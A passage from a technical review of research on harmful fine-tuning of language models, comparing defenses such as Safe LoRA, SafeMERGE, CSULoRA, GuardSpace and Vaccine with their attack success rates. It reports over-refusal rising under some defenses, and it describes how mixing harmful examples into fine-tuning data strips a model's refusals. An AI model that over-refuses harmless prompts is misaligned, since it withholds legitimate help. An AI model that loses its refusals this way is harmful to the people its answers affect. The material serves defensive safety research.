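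Alssum and colleagues needed fewer safety examples. With 50, DER kept ASR to 3.5% even when 10% of the GSM8K training set was harmful, compared with 2.3% with 250. Their model already had safety training, which the examples only had to preserve, and it was fine-tuned on 5,000 task examples instead of 20,000. The tests and training methods also differed, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

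The number of safety examples limits how many kinds of harm they can cover, and their share of the data determines how often the model trains on them. With the batch size of 128 that Pham and colleagues used, 100 safety examples among 20,000 leave slightly more than half of the batches with none. Ten among 50,000 would appear in only about one batch in 40, leaving long stretches in which nothing counteracts the task data. In one study of LoRA projection, a few safety examples did fail to preserve safety when mixed with 50,000 Alpaca records.

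*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) tests dilution more directly. The researchers kept 4,000 safety examples and increased the general training data from 4,000 examples to 20,000. Both the gain in safety and the loss of general ability shrank. They call this trade-off inherent to full fine-tuning but recommend LoRA to add safety while preserving performance, so the trade-off may come more from the training method than from a conflict between safety and general ability.

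The share of safety examples also affects over-refusal. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) greatly increased the number of refusals in the safety training of a small Brazilian-Portuguese model but kept the number of general examples fixed. The share of general examples fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled.

Adding more safety data can even raise ASR. Zhang and colleagues found this on GSM8K as they increased the share of BeaverTails examples, which is unsurprising given that dataset's quality. With Aegis, a few examples lowered ASR sharply, but adding more sometimes raised it again. They suggest that the model may overfit to the few kinds of risk in the selected examples. Random variation could explain some of these increases, since Fraser and colleagues saw a nine-point range when they changed only the random seed.

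A reasonable starting point for a model that already refuses is to make clear refusals 1% to 5% of the training data. *GR-SAP* (2026), which has the model generate its own safety data, uses 10% by default. A base model that has to learn refusal from scratch probably needs several hundred examples, regardless of their share of the data.

### Compatible goals and the cause of the loss

The mixed runs on GSM8K show that a model's weights can support both much better mathematics and refusal of direct harmful requests. This is good evidence against a large, unavoidable conflict between the two. GSM8K is a fairly easy case, however, because its math problems hardly overlap with harmful requests. A similar result for computer security or chemistry would be more surprising.

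Alssum and colleagues also tested a method called A-GEM, which gives better evidence about the cause. It uses stored safety examples only to check each update. Let $g$ be the gradient of the task loss and $g_s$ the gradient of the loss on the safety examples. If $g^\top g_s$ is negative, a step that improves the task would make the model less safe, so the method replaces $g$ with

$$g - \frac{g^\top g_s}{\|g_s\|^2}\,g_s$$

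This removes the part of the update that would raise the safety loss and keeps the rest. A-GEM scored the same as ordinary fine-tuning on film reviews (95.4%) and on the main programming test (20.7%), with ASR of 1.6% and 0.4%. In mathematics, its accuracy was 22.6%, compared with 24.8% for ordinary fine-tuning, and ASR was 0.9%. If the model had needed the removed part to learn these tasks, it should have learned much less, so most of the harm to safety came from changes it didn't need. A-GEM worked less well when 10% of the training data were harmful and the two sets of data contradicted each other, with ASR between 6.8% and 16.6%.

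Prevention changes the training from the first step, so it gives only partial evidence about why fine-tuning weakens safety. Comparison runs without safety examples show that ordinary fine-tuning makes models answer harmful requests more often. They don't show whether those models have lost the ability to refuse or only stopped using it, or whether the damage can be separated from the way they learned the task. To find out, researchers have to start with the damaged model and try to undo the damage without removing the skill.

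## Projecting LoRA updates after fine-tuning

Because LoRA keeps its update separate from the original weights, a developer can edit what a model learned in fine-tuning without retraining it. If removing part of the update restores the model's refusals and leaves the new skill intact, the skill didn't depend on that part. Repairs that retrain the model are harder to interpret because they also teach it something new.

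### How Safe LoRA edits an update

The best-known method of this kind is *Safe LoRA*, by Hsu and colleagues. It uses no data and no training, only the weights of a chat model and of the base model it came from. For each weight matrix that LoRA adapted, the method has four steps:

1. Subtract the base model's weights from the chat model's to get $V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{base}}$. This difference includes everything that alignment changed, so it reflects training to follow instructions as well as training to refuse.
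2. Build a matrix $C$ from $V$ and multiply the LoRA update $\Delta W = AB^T$ by it. The product is meant to keep only the part of the update that lies in the directions along which alignment moved the weights.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between the update and its projected form:

$$s = \frac{\langle \Delta W,\, C\Delta W\rangle_F}{\|\Delta W\|_F\,\|C\Delta W\|_F}$$

4. If $s$ is below a threshold $\tau$, replace $\Delta W$ with $C\Delta W$. Otherwise leave it alone.

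The subscript $F$ means that the formula treats each matrix as one long list of numbers. Hsu and colleagues hypothesise that updates that deviate strongly from $V$ cause the loss of safety, so they edit only those and leave the rest unchanged to preserve the skill learned in fine-tuning.

They give two versions of the projection. The exact one is the textbook formula for projecting onto the space spanned by the columns of $V$:

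$$\hat C = V(V^TV)^{-1}V^T$$

The approximate one, which they use in the main experiments, avoids the slow matrix inverse:

$$C = \frac{VV^T}{\|V\|_F}$$

It takes about 0.009 seconds to compute, against 2.2 seconds for the exact version.

### What the two matrices do

When $V$ is square, as it is for the attention matrices that Hsu and colleagues adapted in Llama-2-7B, the exact formula either does nothing or is undefined. If $V$ has full rank, then $(V^TV)^{-1} = V^{-1}(V^T)^{-1}$, so $\hat C$ is the identity matrix. Projection then changes nothing, because every possible update already lies in the "safety subspace". If $V$ doesn't have full rank, $V^TV$ has no inverse.

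Yet Hsu and colleagues report that the exact version lowered the average harmfulness of a maliciously fine-tuned model from 4.66 to 1.18 on the five-point scale. An identity matrix couldn't do that, so the matrix they computed must have differed from the one in the formula, perhaps because rounding errors grow very large when a computer inverts a nearly singular matrix.

The approximate version does change the update, but it isn't a projection. In an invented case where alignment changed the weights three times as much in one direction as in the other, $V = \mathrm{diag}(3, 1)$. Then $VV^T = \mathrm{diag}(9, 1)$ and $\|V\|_F = \sqrt{10}$, so $C$ multiplies the update's components in those directions by about 2.85 and 0.32. It amplifies the component in the direction that alignment changed most and weakens the other, whereas a true projection would multiply each by 1 or 0.

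The multipliers also depend on the size of $V$. With $V = \mathrm{diag}(0.03, 0.01)$, they are about 0.028 and 0.003, so nearly all of the update disappears. Real differences between chat and base weights are small. If $V$ were a random $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ matrix with entries of about 0.001, even the largest multiplier would be roughly 0.004. A real $V$ is more concentrated in a few directions, and the parts of the update along those directions would survive better, but the projection could still delete most of the update.

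The similarity test is also a bit odd. In the example, an update that lies entirely in the weaker direction keeps its direction after multiplication by $C$. Its similarity is therefore 1, so the method leaves it unchanged, even though alignment changed the weights least in that direction.

Even a perfect projection onto a safety subspace could preserve a harmful update, because a subspace that contains a direction also contains its opposite. Harmful fine-tuning might reverse the change that alignment made, moving the weights along $-V$, and projecting onto the span of $V$ would keep that update in full. To avoid this, *ASCENT* (2026) estimates whether the update helps or harms safety along each safety-related direction and suppresses only the harmful components.

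### Results on Llama 2

The edit worked well on Llama-2-7B-Chat, whatever the matrix does. The original model had an ASR of 3.03%. The first two rows of the table measure skill by ROUGE-1, which scores a summary from 0 to 100 by the words it shares with a human-written summary. The last two rows use MT-Bench, the 10-point test of general instruction-following.

| Fine-tuning data | Skill, original | Skill, LoRA | Skill, Safe LoRA | ASR, LoRA | ASR, Safe LoRA |
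|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples | 34 | 50.66 | 49.79 | 45.45% | 8.79% |
| Dialogue summaries only | 34 | 49.57 | 50.96 | 9.70% | 3.94% |
| Alpaca | 6.31 | 5.06 | 5.62 | 86.67% | 6.67% |
| 100 harmful examples only | 6.31 | 4.54 | 6.34 | 95.76% | 3.03% |

In the first row, fine-tuning raised the summary score by almost 17 points, and the edited model kept about 95% of that gain while becoming much less likely to answer harmful requests. The method changed only 7 of the 64 adapted matrices. When half of the training data were harmful, it changed 34, and the summary score still didn't fall (48.24 before the edit, 49.71 after).

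On Alpaca, Safe LoRA did far better than mixing in safety examples, which left ASR at 80%. But that comparison used only ten safety examples among some 50,000 records. The ASR figures also overstate the danger, because Hsu and colleagues counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. The Alpaca model's answers averaged 2.25 out of 5 for harmfulness, so many of the counted attacks probably produced fairly harmless answers.

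The last row can't show whether a repair preserves a useful skill, because the purely harmful dataset doesn't teach one. The best possible outcome is the original model, which a developer could get by removing the adapter. Safe LoRA edited every adapted matrix in this test, and the result was almost the same as the original model in MT-Bench score, harmfulness and ASR, as one would expect if the edit shrank the update to almost nothing. Alpaca has a milder form of the same problem, because training on it lowered the MT-Bench score and undoing the training would raise it.

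For the purely harmful case, Hsu and colleagues also rebuilt $V$, replacing the base model with a chat model that had lost its safety through fine-tuning on a few harmful examples. The repaired model behaved almost the same as before. If the repair depended on the exact directions in $V$, changing $V$ this much would probably have had a larger effect.

Even if the projection effectively deletes the updates, the result on the dialogue summaries would mean that updates to a few matrices caused most of the damage to safety and that the model could still summarise without them. A good control would be to set the updates in the same seven matrices to zero and see whether the model behaves differently from one repaired with Safe LoRA.

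### Results on other models

The method did less well elsewhere. After training Gemma on the mixed summary data, Hsu and colleagues cut its ASR from 93.33% to 32.42%, but the model lost 3.5 of the 17.6 points it had gained. For Llama-3-8B, they had to edit about 35% of the adapted matrices. Fine-tuning on clean summaries had barely affected that model's safety, and the edit lowered ASR only from 7.27% to 6.97% while reducing skill by 1.4 points.

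Later studies that used Safe LoRA as a baseline found much larger differences between models. In *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B on GSM8K with harmful examples mixed in, which raised accuracy from 49.0% to 66.4%. Safe LoRA then reduced the share of unsafe answers from 30.0% to 10.4%, but it also lowered accuracy to 50.4%, removing nearly all of the gain.

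Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that Safe LoRA's effect depended heavily on the threshold $\tau$. At $\tau = 0.5$, the method slightly raised Mistral's average ASR, from 69.6% to 72.4%. In a separate run, raising $\tau$ to 1.0 lowered ASR from 77.5% to 50.4%, close to the original model's rate. On Llama, the method nearly halved ASR at the lower threshold, from 38.3% to 20.3%, but refusals of difficult harmless prompts rose from 11.1% to 43.7%. Safe LoRA may have restored some of that over-refusal from the original model.

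So the good result on dialogue summaries doesn't generalise reliably. Vishnubhotla and colleagues have since re-tested the method on tasks with verifiable answers.

### Merging in a safe adapter

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, use Safe LoRA's similarity test to choose which matrices to edit, but not its edit. They first train a second LoRA adapter on safety examples. Wherever the task update falls below the threshold, they blend the two:

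$$\Delta W_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\Delta W_{\text{task}} + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta W_{\text{safe}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.7$, for example, the merged update is 70% task and 30% safety. A developer needs to train the safety adapter only once per model and can reuse it for other tasks.

Each cell in the table gives accuracy on the task, then the share of unsafe answers to a set of directly harmful requests. PubMedQA consists of questions about biomedical research.

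| Model and task | Original | Fine-tuned | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | 22.7%, 5.0% | 27.4%, 27.8% | 26.2%, 10.2% | 27.0%, 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 73.8%, 11.3% | 78.2%, 28.3% | 77.9%, 15.1% | 78.5%, 8.8% |
| Qwen-2-7B, GSM8K | 58.4%, 18.2% | 70.1%, 25.3% | 74.4%, 22.3% | 72.9%, 8.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, GSM8K | 54.6%, 14.2% | 77.0%, 22.1% | 78.1%, 19.4% | 78.4%, 10.1% |
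| Llama-2-7B, PubMedQA | 55.2%, 5.0% | 72.6%, 12.5% | 71.4%, 10.7% | 72.2%, 8.1% |

In the Qwen-2 row, Safe LoRA kept the model's new skill but restored little safety, whereas in the test by Zhang, Yang and colleagues it restored much of the model's safety but destroyed its new skill. SafeMERGE achieved both mathematical skill and refusal on Qwen-2, so the trade-off between them seems to come from the repair method rather than the model.

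SafeMERGE is less informative about what went wrong during fine-tuning, because its second adapter adds new safety training. Four of the five merged models in the table had unsafe-answer rates more than 2.6 points lower than Safe LoRA's, and the Llama-3.1 and Qwen models ended up safer than they were before fine-tuning.

The choice of matrices also matters. When Djuhera and colleagues selected them by how far the projection moved each update, instead of by its angle, Llama-3.1's accuracy on GSM8K fell to 42.1%, and 17.4% of its answers were still unsafe. Merging can evidently do a lot of damage to a skill when applied to the wrong part of the model.

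### Shrinking an update instead of cutting it

*CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) replaces Safe LoRA's all-or-nothing rule with gradual shrinkage. It also fixes the problem of the identity matrix by keeping only the strongest directions in $V$, which together account for 95% of its squared size. This gives true projectors, $P_L$ for a layer's outputs and $P_R$ for its inputs.

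The two projectors split an update into four blocks. One block lies inside the alignment directions on both sides, two lie inside on one side only, and one lies outside on both. The method keeps the fully aligned block and multiplies each of the others by

$$\gamma_b = \frac{1}{1 + E_b/E_{\text{ref}}}, \qquad E_{\text{ref}} = E_{\text{aligned}} + 0.05\,E_{\text{total}}$$

where $E_b$ is the block's squared size. Suppose the aligned block accounts for 40% of an update's squared size and the others for 30%, 20% and 10%. Then $E_{\text{ref}}$ is 45%, and the method scales the other three blocks by 0.60, 0.69 and 0.82. If the entire update lay in a single block outside the alignment directions, the factor would be about 0.05.

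The researchers fine-tuned two small models on 19,000 examples of following detailed instructions, plus 1,000 harmful examples. They measured skill as average accuracy on IFEval, which automatically checks whether an answer follows instructions about things like length and format.

| Model | Measure | Original | LoRA | Safe LoRA | CSULoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Skill | 73.6% | 83.0% | 80.9% | 79.2% |
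| Llama-3.2-3B | ASR | 2.7% | 60.6% | 62.1% | 1.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Skill | 76.5% | 84.4% | 85.1% | 85.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | ASR | 2.5% | 48.9% | 4.0% | 1.4% |

CSULoRA restored safety in both models. Gemma kept all of its new skill, but Llama lost about 40% of what it had gained. Safe LoRA did almost as well on Gemma and failed completely on Llama at the same threshold. Each result comes from a single run, and the ASR comes from a search for refusal phrases, so small differences between methods aren't reliable.

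Marchenko Breneur and colleagues caution that their subspace is only a proxy, which may be incomplete or mixed up with learning unrelated to safety.

### Whether safety has a subspace of its own

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) argue that this mixing is normal. They built proper projectors from the strongest directions in $V$ for five Llama and Qwen models. If these directions were specific to safety, removing them from an update should affect harmful behaviour and skill very differently.

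In the most realistic test, they fine-tuned models on mathematics problems with 20% harmful examples mixed in, then removed parts of the update. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, fine-tuning had raised accuracy on GSM8K from 20% to 30% and harmfulness from 1.74 to 3.08 on the five-point scale. Removing half of the directions lowered accuracy to 25% and harmfulness to 2.15. Removing half of a set of random directions gave the same figures, so targeting alignment worked no better than shrinking the update at random.

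Ponkshe and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping only the part of an update inside the alignment directions, which is what Safe LoRA is supposed to do. After purely harmful training, Llama 2's harmfulness was 2.61 when they kept the part in the strongest half of the alignment directions and 2.15 when they kept the part in a random half. The same comparison for mathematics gave accuracies of 26% and 25%. They conclude that these directions have a strong effect on behaviour in general, whether useful or harmful. On this model, the directions look somewhat more important for harm than for mathematics. This counts against Safe LoRA's rationale, because keeping them preserved more of the harm.

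A third experiment compared updates with each other. For the main directions $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ of two updates, with $k_1$ and $k_2$ directions each, the overlap is

$$\frac{\|Q_1^TQ_2\|_F^2}{\min(k_1,k_2)}$$

which is 0 for updates at right angles and 1 when one set of directions contains the other. Harmful training reverses alignment, so one might expect those two updates to share the most directions. They never did. Harmful training and mathematics training often overlapped more.

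*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, published in October 2025, seems to show the opposite. Mou and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on 4,000 disguised harmful requests paired with safe answers. Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell from 18.3% to 0.45%, while its accuracy on competition mathematics barely changed, from 45.8% to 45.6%. Full fine-tuning on the same data reduced the mathematics score to 32.6%. The main directions of the LoRA update had a similarity below 0.1 to those of the original weights, compared with more than 0.4 for full fine-tuning. Mou and colleagues conclude that LoRA puts safety in a nearly separate subspace.

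Mou and colleagues compared a safety update with the weights the model already had, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues compared it with updates from other training. Suppose the original weights use only direction $x$, safety training moves the weights along $y$, and mathematics training moves them along $y + z$. The safety update is at right angles to the original weights but only 45 degrees from the mathematics update, so both papers would be correct about this model.

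Random directions in a high-dimensional space are also nearly orthogonal, so near-orthogonality isn't evidence that safety has a special place in the model. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions have a typical similarity of about 0.016, and the largest similarity among 64 random pairs would be about 0.04. A value below 0.1 means that the safety update mostly avoids the directions the model uses most.

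The negative result is also limited because Ponkshe and colleagues compared the dominant directions of each update, and safety could depend on a weak one. Two sets of points can spread out in the same hundred directions and still be separable along a single line. The heavy overlap that Ponkshe and colleagues found in internal states can therefore be consistent with the work by Zhao and colleagues, who found a direction that tracks harmfulness. Ponkshe and colleagues say that their claims are compatible with steering refusal along such directions.

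Their attempt to isolate safety from general alignment was also weak. They trained base models on the "safe" answers in BeaverTails, many of which are not refusals. Llama 2's harmfulness score fell only from 4.27 to 3.54, so the update they called safety-specific had not made the model very safe. The comparisons that used Meta's own chat model are more convincing.

More direct evidence of interference comes from adding a safety adapter to a task adapter. *Jailbreak to Protect* (2026) reports a harmfulness score of 4.7 and task accuracy of 74.0% after simple addition. First weakening the parts of the safety adapter that overlapped with the task raised harmfulness to 8.4 and accuracy to 77.5%. This looks like a trade-off, but stronger settings gave accuracies of 75.8% and 77.2%, so chance could explain much of the accuracy gap. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*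 (2026) assumes this entanglement and tries to reorganise the weights so that safety and task learning separate more cleanly.

### Constraining the update during training

Even if safety and a skill share directions, they may not conflict. In the earlier two-weight example, where $(1, -1)$ solves both tasks, projecting away the change to the first weight restores the old task but half undoes the new one, just as retraining on the old task alone did. The projection fails only because it removes part of the update without letting the model compensate.

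Training with the first weight fixed at 1 would go straight to $(1, -1)$. Null-space methods apply this idea to language models. They prevent damage to safety rather than repair it, but they are a fairer test of whether learning a skill requires the changes that cause the damage.

GuardSpace, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, starts by running harmful prompts through the model and collecting the inputs to each layer in a matrix $X$. It then finds the directions $\hat Q$ in which $XX^T$ has eigenvalue zero, meaning that the harmful prompts never use them, and forms the projector $P = \hat Q\hat Q^T$. Training can change the adapter only through $P$. Since $PX = 0$,

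$$(W' + BAP)X = W'X$$

where $W'$ is the frozen part of the weights. However much the adapter learns, the layer treats those harmful prompts exactly as before.

In practice the guarantee must be approximate. The researchers used 520 prompts, and at ten tokens each these would supply 5,200 inputs to a layer with only 4,096 dimensions. The inputs would probably use every direction to some extent, so $P$ would be zero and the adapter could learn nothing. The method presumably has to treat very small eigenvalues as zero.

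GuardSpace worked well on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which started with 13.8% accuracy on GSM8K and 2.4% unsafe answers. After training on GSM8K with 10% harmful examples, ordinary LoRA reached 23.8% accuracy with 56.0% unsafe answers, while GuardSpace reached 28.0% with 3.6%. GuardSpace also starts the adapter from the parts of the original weights that matter least for harmful prompts. Removing this step raised unsafe answers only to 5.2%, but removing the projector raised them to 52.0%, so the projector accounted for nearly all of the reduction in unsafe answers. *SafeAnchor* (2026) extends the approach to a series of fine-tuning tasks, using Fisher information to find the directions that matter for safety and keeping later updates at right angles to them.

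This is stronger evidence that learning mathematics does not conflict with refusal than any of the edits made after training provide. The model learned at least as much mathematics when it could hardly change how it processed harmful prompts, so the changes that made the ordinary LoRA model unsafe were not needed to learn it. Gemma-2-9B is less useful here because its accuracy fell from 77.2% to 69.8% with LoRA and 70.2% with GuardSpace.

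School mathematics is still the easy case. A model learning computer security would have to change how it handles prompts that closely resemble the ones the projector protects. If the conflict explanation is right about such fields, projecting the updates should noticeably slow the learning of legitimate security work.

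## Training the model to withstand perturbation before fine-tuning

GuardSpace limits what fine-tuning can change. A company that sells fine-tuning can also act earlier, by training the model's refusals to withstand disturbance before any customer uploads data. It has to do this without knowing what the data will contain, but it needs to do it only once and can then fine-tune each customer's copy in the ordinary way. If the model stays safe after fine-tuning, that supports the explanation that safety is lost through generic disruption, provided the model still learns new tasks as well as before and isn't staying safe only because it learns everything more slowly.

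### Drift in hidden representations

Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) present the main method of this kind in *Vaccine*. They trained the base Llama-2-7B model on 2,000 harmful prompts paired with safe answers, then fine-tuned it to label film reviews as positive or negative. In some runs they replaced part of the 1,000 fine-tuning examples with harmful ones. After fine-tuning, they ran the safety examples through the model again and compared its hidden representations (the lists of numbers that each attention layer outputs) with those from before.

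If fine-tuning adds $\Delta W$ to a layer's weights $W$, the layer's output for an input $x$ changes from $Wx$ to

$$Wx + \Delta W x$$

The drift is the length of the extra term $\Delta W x$. GuardSpace is designed to keep this term at zero for harmful prompts, whereas Vaccine trains the model to tolerate it.

Both the drift and the model's loss on the safety examples grew with the share of harmful data. In one run, the drift began to climb after about 1,000 steps and the loss after about 1,500. Huang and colleagues conclude that drift breaks alignment. The timing is consistent with this, but a model that is learning to comply with harmful prompts has to process them differently, so the drift may just be the internal side of the new behaviour rather than its cause. The result also fits generic disruption rather poorly, because the drift depended on what the examples contained even though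 every run used the same number of them.

### The min-max objective

Vaccine changes only the safety training. Let $\epsilon = (\epsilon_1, \dots, \epsilon_L)$ be a set of perturbations, one for each layer's output, and let $\mathcal{L}_i(w, \epsilon)$ be the loss on safety example $i$ when the model has weights $w$ and someone adds these perturbations. Training solves

$$\min_{w}\;\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}_i(w,\epsilon)$$

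The inner part finds the perturbation, of total length at most $\rho$, that most damages the safe answers. The outer part adjusts the weights so that the model still gives those answers under that perturbation.

Finding the exact worst case would be slow, so the method uses a linear approximation. Write $g_l$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to layer $l$'s output, and $g$ for all these gradients joined together. A small perturbation raises the loss by about $\epsilon \cdot g$. This can't exceed $\rho\|g\|$, and it reaches that value when $\epsilon$ points in the same direction as $g$. The worst perturbation is therefore the gradient scaled to a fixed length:

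$$\epsilon_l^* = \rho\,\frac{g_l}{\|g\|}$$

For example, if two layers have gradients of lengths 3 and 4, then $\|g\|$ is 5. If $\rho = 2$, their perturbations have lengths 1.2 and 1.6, so the more sensitive layer gets the larger perturbation.

Each training step needs two forward and backward passes:

1. Run a batch of safety examples forward through the model, then backward to get the gradients $g_l$.
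2. Scale the gradients to get the perturbations.
3. Run the same batch forward again, adding $\epsilon_l^*$ to each layer's output.
4. Run backward again to get the gradient for the weights, and update them.

Training then discards the perturbations and carries only the weights over to the next step. The second pass roughly doubles the time per training step, from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds for Llama-2-7B.

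### Results with and without Vaccine

Huang and colleagues gave the models 500 unseen harmful instructions and measured safety with a harmful score, the share of answers that a classifier labels unsafe. The table compares ordinary safety training with Vaccine after fine-tuning on 1,000 film-review examples.

| Share of harmful data | Harmful score, ordinary | Harmful score, Vaccine | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, Vaccine |
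|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48.6% | 42.4% | 94.2% | 92.6% |
| 1% | 49.8% | 42.2% | 94.4% | 92.6% |
| 5% | 52.6% | 42.8% | 94.8% | 93.0% |
| 10% | 55.2% | 48.2% | 94.4% | 93.8% |
| 20% | 60.0% | 56.6% | 94.2% | 95.0% |

Vaccine gave a lower harmful score in every row, but neither model was very safe. The Vaccine model had a harmful score of 43.8% before it saw any user data. Much of its advantage also appeared with clean data, so the advantage may reflect better safety training rather than resistance to fine-tuning. The rise in score as harmful data are added is a better measure of resistance. At 5% harmful data, the ordinary model's score was 4.0 points above its clean result, while the Vaccine model's was only 0.4 points above. At 20%, the ordinary model's score had risen 11.4 points and the Vaccine model's 14.2, so Vaccine no longer provided resistance.

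Results on other tasks and models were similar. When the task was sorting news articles, Vaccine lowered the harmful score from 52.6% to 41.6% with no loss of accuracy. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, it lowered the score only from 68.4% to 65.0%, and accuracy fell from 23.4% to 22.4%. With the smaller OPT-2.7B model and with Vicuna-7B, harmful scores on the film-review task fell by about six points and accuracy by about one point.

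Fine-tuning on film reviews is an odd way to measure safety, because it trains the model to answer in one word. A model with no safety training scored just 34.2% for harmfulness after fine-tuning on clean reviews. When asked how to make counterfeit money, it replied "counterfeit", which the classifier counted as harmless.

### Perturbing fewer layers

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Targeted Vaccine* that Vaccine perturbs more layers than it needs to. When they perturbed only about the first 20 of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers, the harmful score after fine-tuning was 14.6%, compared with 23.8% when they perturbed all 32. The last ten layers also had the smallest gradients on harmful examples.

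Their method uses those gradients to choose layers. It measures the length $s_l$ of each layer's gradient on a batch of harmful prompts with harmful answers, then selects layers at random with probability

$$p_l = \frac{s_l}{\sum_k s_k}$$

At each step it perturbs and trains only the selected layers, normally eight, and freezes the rest. This cut peak memory from 34 to 23 gigabytes, which fits on a consumer graphics card. Unlike Vaccine, the method needs some harmful examples (200 in these tests).

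Each cell in the table gives the harmful score, then task accuracy, after fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on data that were 10% harmful.

| Task | Ordinary | Vaccine | Targeted Vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 30.9%, 95.0% | 23.8%, 92.0% | 15.0%, 92.4% |
| News articles | 34.1%, 89.2% | 27.5%, 86.4% | 9.6%, 86.8% |
| GSM8K | 69.7%, 17.6% | 34.3%, 14.0% | 18.0%, 14.0% |

These tests are more informative than the original ones, because all three models had harmful scores of about 1% after fine-tuning on clean film reviews. Both methods made the model meaningfully safer in these tests. Both also reduced accuracy, including a drop in mathematics of about a fifth of the ordinary model's score.

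### Whether Vaccine slows all learning

The loss of accuracy could mean that Vaccine protects safety by making the model harder to change in any way. The best evidence on this comes from runs in which Huang and colleagues varied the number of film-review examples, 5% of them harmful. Each cell again shows the harmful score followed by accuracy.

| Training examples | Ordinary | Vaccine |
|---|---|---|
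| 500 | 49.6%, 93.0% | 41.4%, 90.8% |
| 1,000 | 52.8%, 94.8% | 42.8%, 93.0% |
| 1,500 | 54.6%, 95.6% | 48.6%, 94.6% |
| 2,000 | 57.6%, 95.8% | 51.4%, 94.4% |
| 2,500 | 61.4%, 95.8% | 55.4%, 95.2% |

The Vaccine model seems to learn the task more slowly, so it is fairer to compare the models at equal accuracy. It needed 1,000 examples to reach the accuracy that the ordinary model had after 500, and the accuracy gap narrowed from 2.2 points to 0.6 as the data grew. When both models were at 93.0% accuracy, the Vaccine model's harmful score was 6.8 points lower, which slower learning alone wouldn't explain. But with 2,500 examples it was no safer than the ordinary model with 1,500, at nearly the same accuracy. So Vaccine did protect safety early on, but its later effect looks more like a delay in the loss of safety. The matching is rough because accuracy was close to its ceiling throughout and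 the test had only 500 reviews.

Stronger perturbations also reduce task accuracy. Raising $\rho$ from 0.01 to 10 lowered the harmful score from 54.4% to 44.2% and accuracy from 94.4% to 89.0%. Still, Vaccine doesn't simply block learning. Huang and colleagues also tried a standard remedy for forgetting that penalises changes to important weights. It kept the harmful score between about 50% and 56% on all four tasks, but accuracy in mathematics was only 5.8%. On that task, Vaccine allowed far more learning but gave much less protection.

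*Panacea* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) retested Vaccine on GSM8K with 10% harmful data and found larger losses. Accuracy fell from 65.6% to 53.9% for Qwen2-7B and from 50.3% to 35.5% for Gemma2-9B, while harmful scores fell by less than four points. One possible reason is slow learning, and another is that the perturbed safety training damaged mathematical ability the models already had. Distinguishing the two would require each model's accuracy just before fine-tuning.

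Other results suggest that resistance doesn't have to slow useful learning. Targeted Vaccine roughly halved Vaccine's harmful score in mathematics at the same accuracy. A different approach even improved accuracy. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, trained a model to refuse while also minimising

$$L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) - \min_{\|\phi-\theta\|\le\rho} L_{\text{harm}}(\phi)$$

where $L_{\text{harm}}$ is the loss on harmful answers. The difference is the most that a small change in the weights could do to make harmful answers more likely. On GSM8K with 20% harmful data, this lowered the harmful score from 23.9% to 13.0% and raised accuracy from 10.9% to 16.0%. *Booster* (2024), an earlier method with nearly the same update, raised accuracy in these tests even when the data were clean, from 12.2% to 16.5%.

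This is good evidence that a model can resist harmful training and still learn mathematics. It gives little support to the idea that generic disruption causes the loss of safety, however, because the method guards against changes that specifically favour harmful answers. Booster attributes the loss of safety to the same kind of change.

Vaccine's own perturbation also has a specific direction, always the one that hurts safety most. When Huang and colleagues tried random noise instead, weak noise left the harmful score at 56.4%, about the same as with ordinary training, and stronger noise cut accuracy to 73.8% with almost no gain in safety. Random noise rarely exposes the few directions that matter for refusal. This suggests that refusals are more vulnerable to perturbations in particular directions than to perturbations in general.

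### Weak results in later comparisons

*Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Vaccine made almost no difference. After fine-tuning on writing database queries, the attack success rate was 14.6% with Vaccine and 15.4% without it, and the task score was 99.4 in both cases.

The setting differed from the original one. Zhang and colleagues started from Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had already trained to refuse, whereas Vaccine is meant to shape that training. Wang and colleagues consider Vaccine inapplicable to such models. The harmful prompts and the judge also differed. The perturbation strength may have been wrong for this model too. A poor choice can make the defence fail, according to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026).

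The fine-tuning data were also harmless, while Huang and colleagues designed Vaccine for data with harmful examples mixed in. That difference may explain the result, but it fits poorly with generic disruption as the cause. Unspecific drift should account for most of the damage when the data are harmless, so a model that tolerates drift should benefit most in that case. Generic disruption could still be the cause if the training moved the hidden representations further than Vaccine had prepared the model for.

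Results on harmless mathematics data are slightly more favourable. Wang and colleagues found that Vaccine lowered the harmful score from 5.2% to 2.3%, but accuracy also fell, from 16.4% to 14.2%. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the harmful score fell from 2.1% to 1.3%, or by about five answers out of 699, with no loss of accuracy.

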